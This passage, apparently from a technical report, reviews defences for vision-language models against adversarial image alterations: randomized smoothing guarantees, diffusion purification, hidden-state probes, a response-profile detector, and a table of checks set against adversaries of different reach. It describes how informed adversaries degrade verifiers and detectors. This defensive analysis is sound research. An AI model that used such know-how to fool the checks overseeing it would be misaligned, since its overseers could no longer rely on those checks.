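In the same comparison, LLaVA-OneVision's unsmoothed probe scored 0.143 on altered GQA images, so smoothing improved the score by at most 0.06 against an informed adversary. The fourth column alone gives the false impression that strong smoothing nearly solved the problem. The researchers did not run this test on Molmo or Gemma.

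Smoothing can come with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee covers something else. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, have a VLM answer many noisy copies of an image and take the most common answer, with a language model grouping replies that mean the same thing. In the simplest case, with two possible answers, suppose the more common one has probability p and the noise has standard deviation σ. No alteration smaller than

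R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can then change the majority answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Earlier work needed at least 10,000 copies per image, and Seferis and colleagues show that a hundredth or a thousandth as many can suffice with little loss.

With σ = 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 and p = 0.9, R is 0.21. Changing every value of a 224×224 colour image by 8/255 gives an alteration of size 12.2, almost 60 times as large. The guarantee also covers only which answer wins the vote, not the reliability score. A guarantee for a gate would have to show that right answers still score above wrong ones after the worst allowed changes to the images in both cases.

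More elaborate treatments use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to rebuild a clean version of the input. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, reviews four diffusion-style defences for text classifiers and multimodal models and finds that none has been tested against an attacker who accounts for the rebuilding step. Given the smoothing results, it would be unwise to rely on such a defence before someone runs that test.

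### Detecting the alteration

A system could also refuse any image that seems altered, without judging the answer. This might work even when the answer is right, because an alteration can leave traces inside the model that don't appear in its text. *Corrupted but Correct* studied such traces in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 200 photographs, each altered by up to 16/255 to push the model towards the caption "A coconut." The attack fell short of its target inside the model for 153 photographs. For 38, it came close, and the model's description also mentioned coconuts.

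Just after the connector, the altered photographs had on average moved towards "coconut" in both groups. The difference between the groups grew in the decoder, where the shift persisted to the last layer for the 38 susceptible images but reversed about halfway through for a sample of the resistant ones. By the last layer, the sampled resistant images were further from "coconut" than their originals had been, although the alteration had no visible effect on the model's text.

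A linear probe on the hidden states just after the connector separated susceptible from resistant images with an AUROC of 0.858, against 0.630 when it used the unaltered versions. According to the study itself, the labels are partly circular, because images were labelled partly by how close they came to the target inside the model, which was measured from the same hidden states that the probe reads.

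The 0.858 comes only from altered images, so it doesn't measure how well a probe would separate altered photographs from ordinary ones. The study proposes a detector between the connector and the decoder but doesn't test one. One of its measurements looks wrong. The word "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th among possible next words after "A" for all 200 photographs, altered or not, which would be very strange if the calculation had used the image.

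Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, built and tested a detector for CLIP-style classifiers. It compares an image with 70 general text prompts about subjects such as animals, vehicles and food, summarises the similarities in 43 numbers, and passes them to a small network. The most useful additions to the basic summary measured how much the similarities changed after a slight shift, blur or change in contrast.

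The detector's AUROC was 0.91 to above 0.99 when the adversary ignored it, and 0.77–0.86 on the two datasets tested when the adversary took it into account. The latter result is better than those of the four older detectors in the same comparison, but the test images were small, with a single label each, and the alterations aimed to change that label. Alterations that preserve a generative VLM's answer might leave weaker traces. The drop also fits Tramèr's argument that a near-perfect detector would imply a far more robust classifier than anyone has built.

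False alarms would be a problem even without an informed adversary. In one test, the detector caught 93% of altered images and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary ones. If one uploaded receipt in 1,000 is altered, a detector with those rates would flag about 50 honest receipts for each forged one. Reviewers could use it to choose which receipts to examine first, but automatically rejecting every flagged receipt would mostly reject honest ones.

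### Matching the check to the adversary

The table lists the checks with some direct evidence for VLMs of 2 to 12 billion parameters. The AUROCs are from Khanmohammadi and colleagues. Robust encoders and self-consistency are left out because nobody appears to have tested either with an answer-preserving test. Where the table lists no check, an important answer needs confirmation from outside the image, such as a stored map for a speed limit or a card payment record for a receipt.

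| What the adversary can reach | Check with evidence behind it | Result and main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; images are unaltered | Correctness probe tested on similar data | 0.70–0.85; output confidence is sometimes better |
| Another VLM, but not the one that answers | Output confidence | AUROC fell by at most 0.05; no such test of probes |
| The answering VLM, but not the verifier | Private verifier | 0.57, a weak gate |
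| The answering VLM and the verifier's decisions | Private verifier | 0.60, from a limited number of attempts |
| The answering VLM and the verifier's scores | None | Verifier falls to 0.48 |
| Everything | None | Verifier falls to 0.29; the answer text alone stays at 0.50–0.68 if the answer doesn't change |
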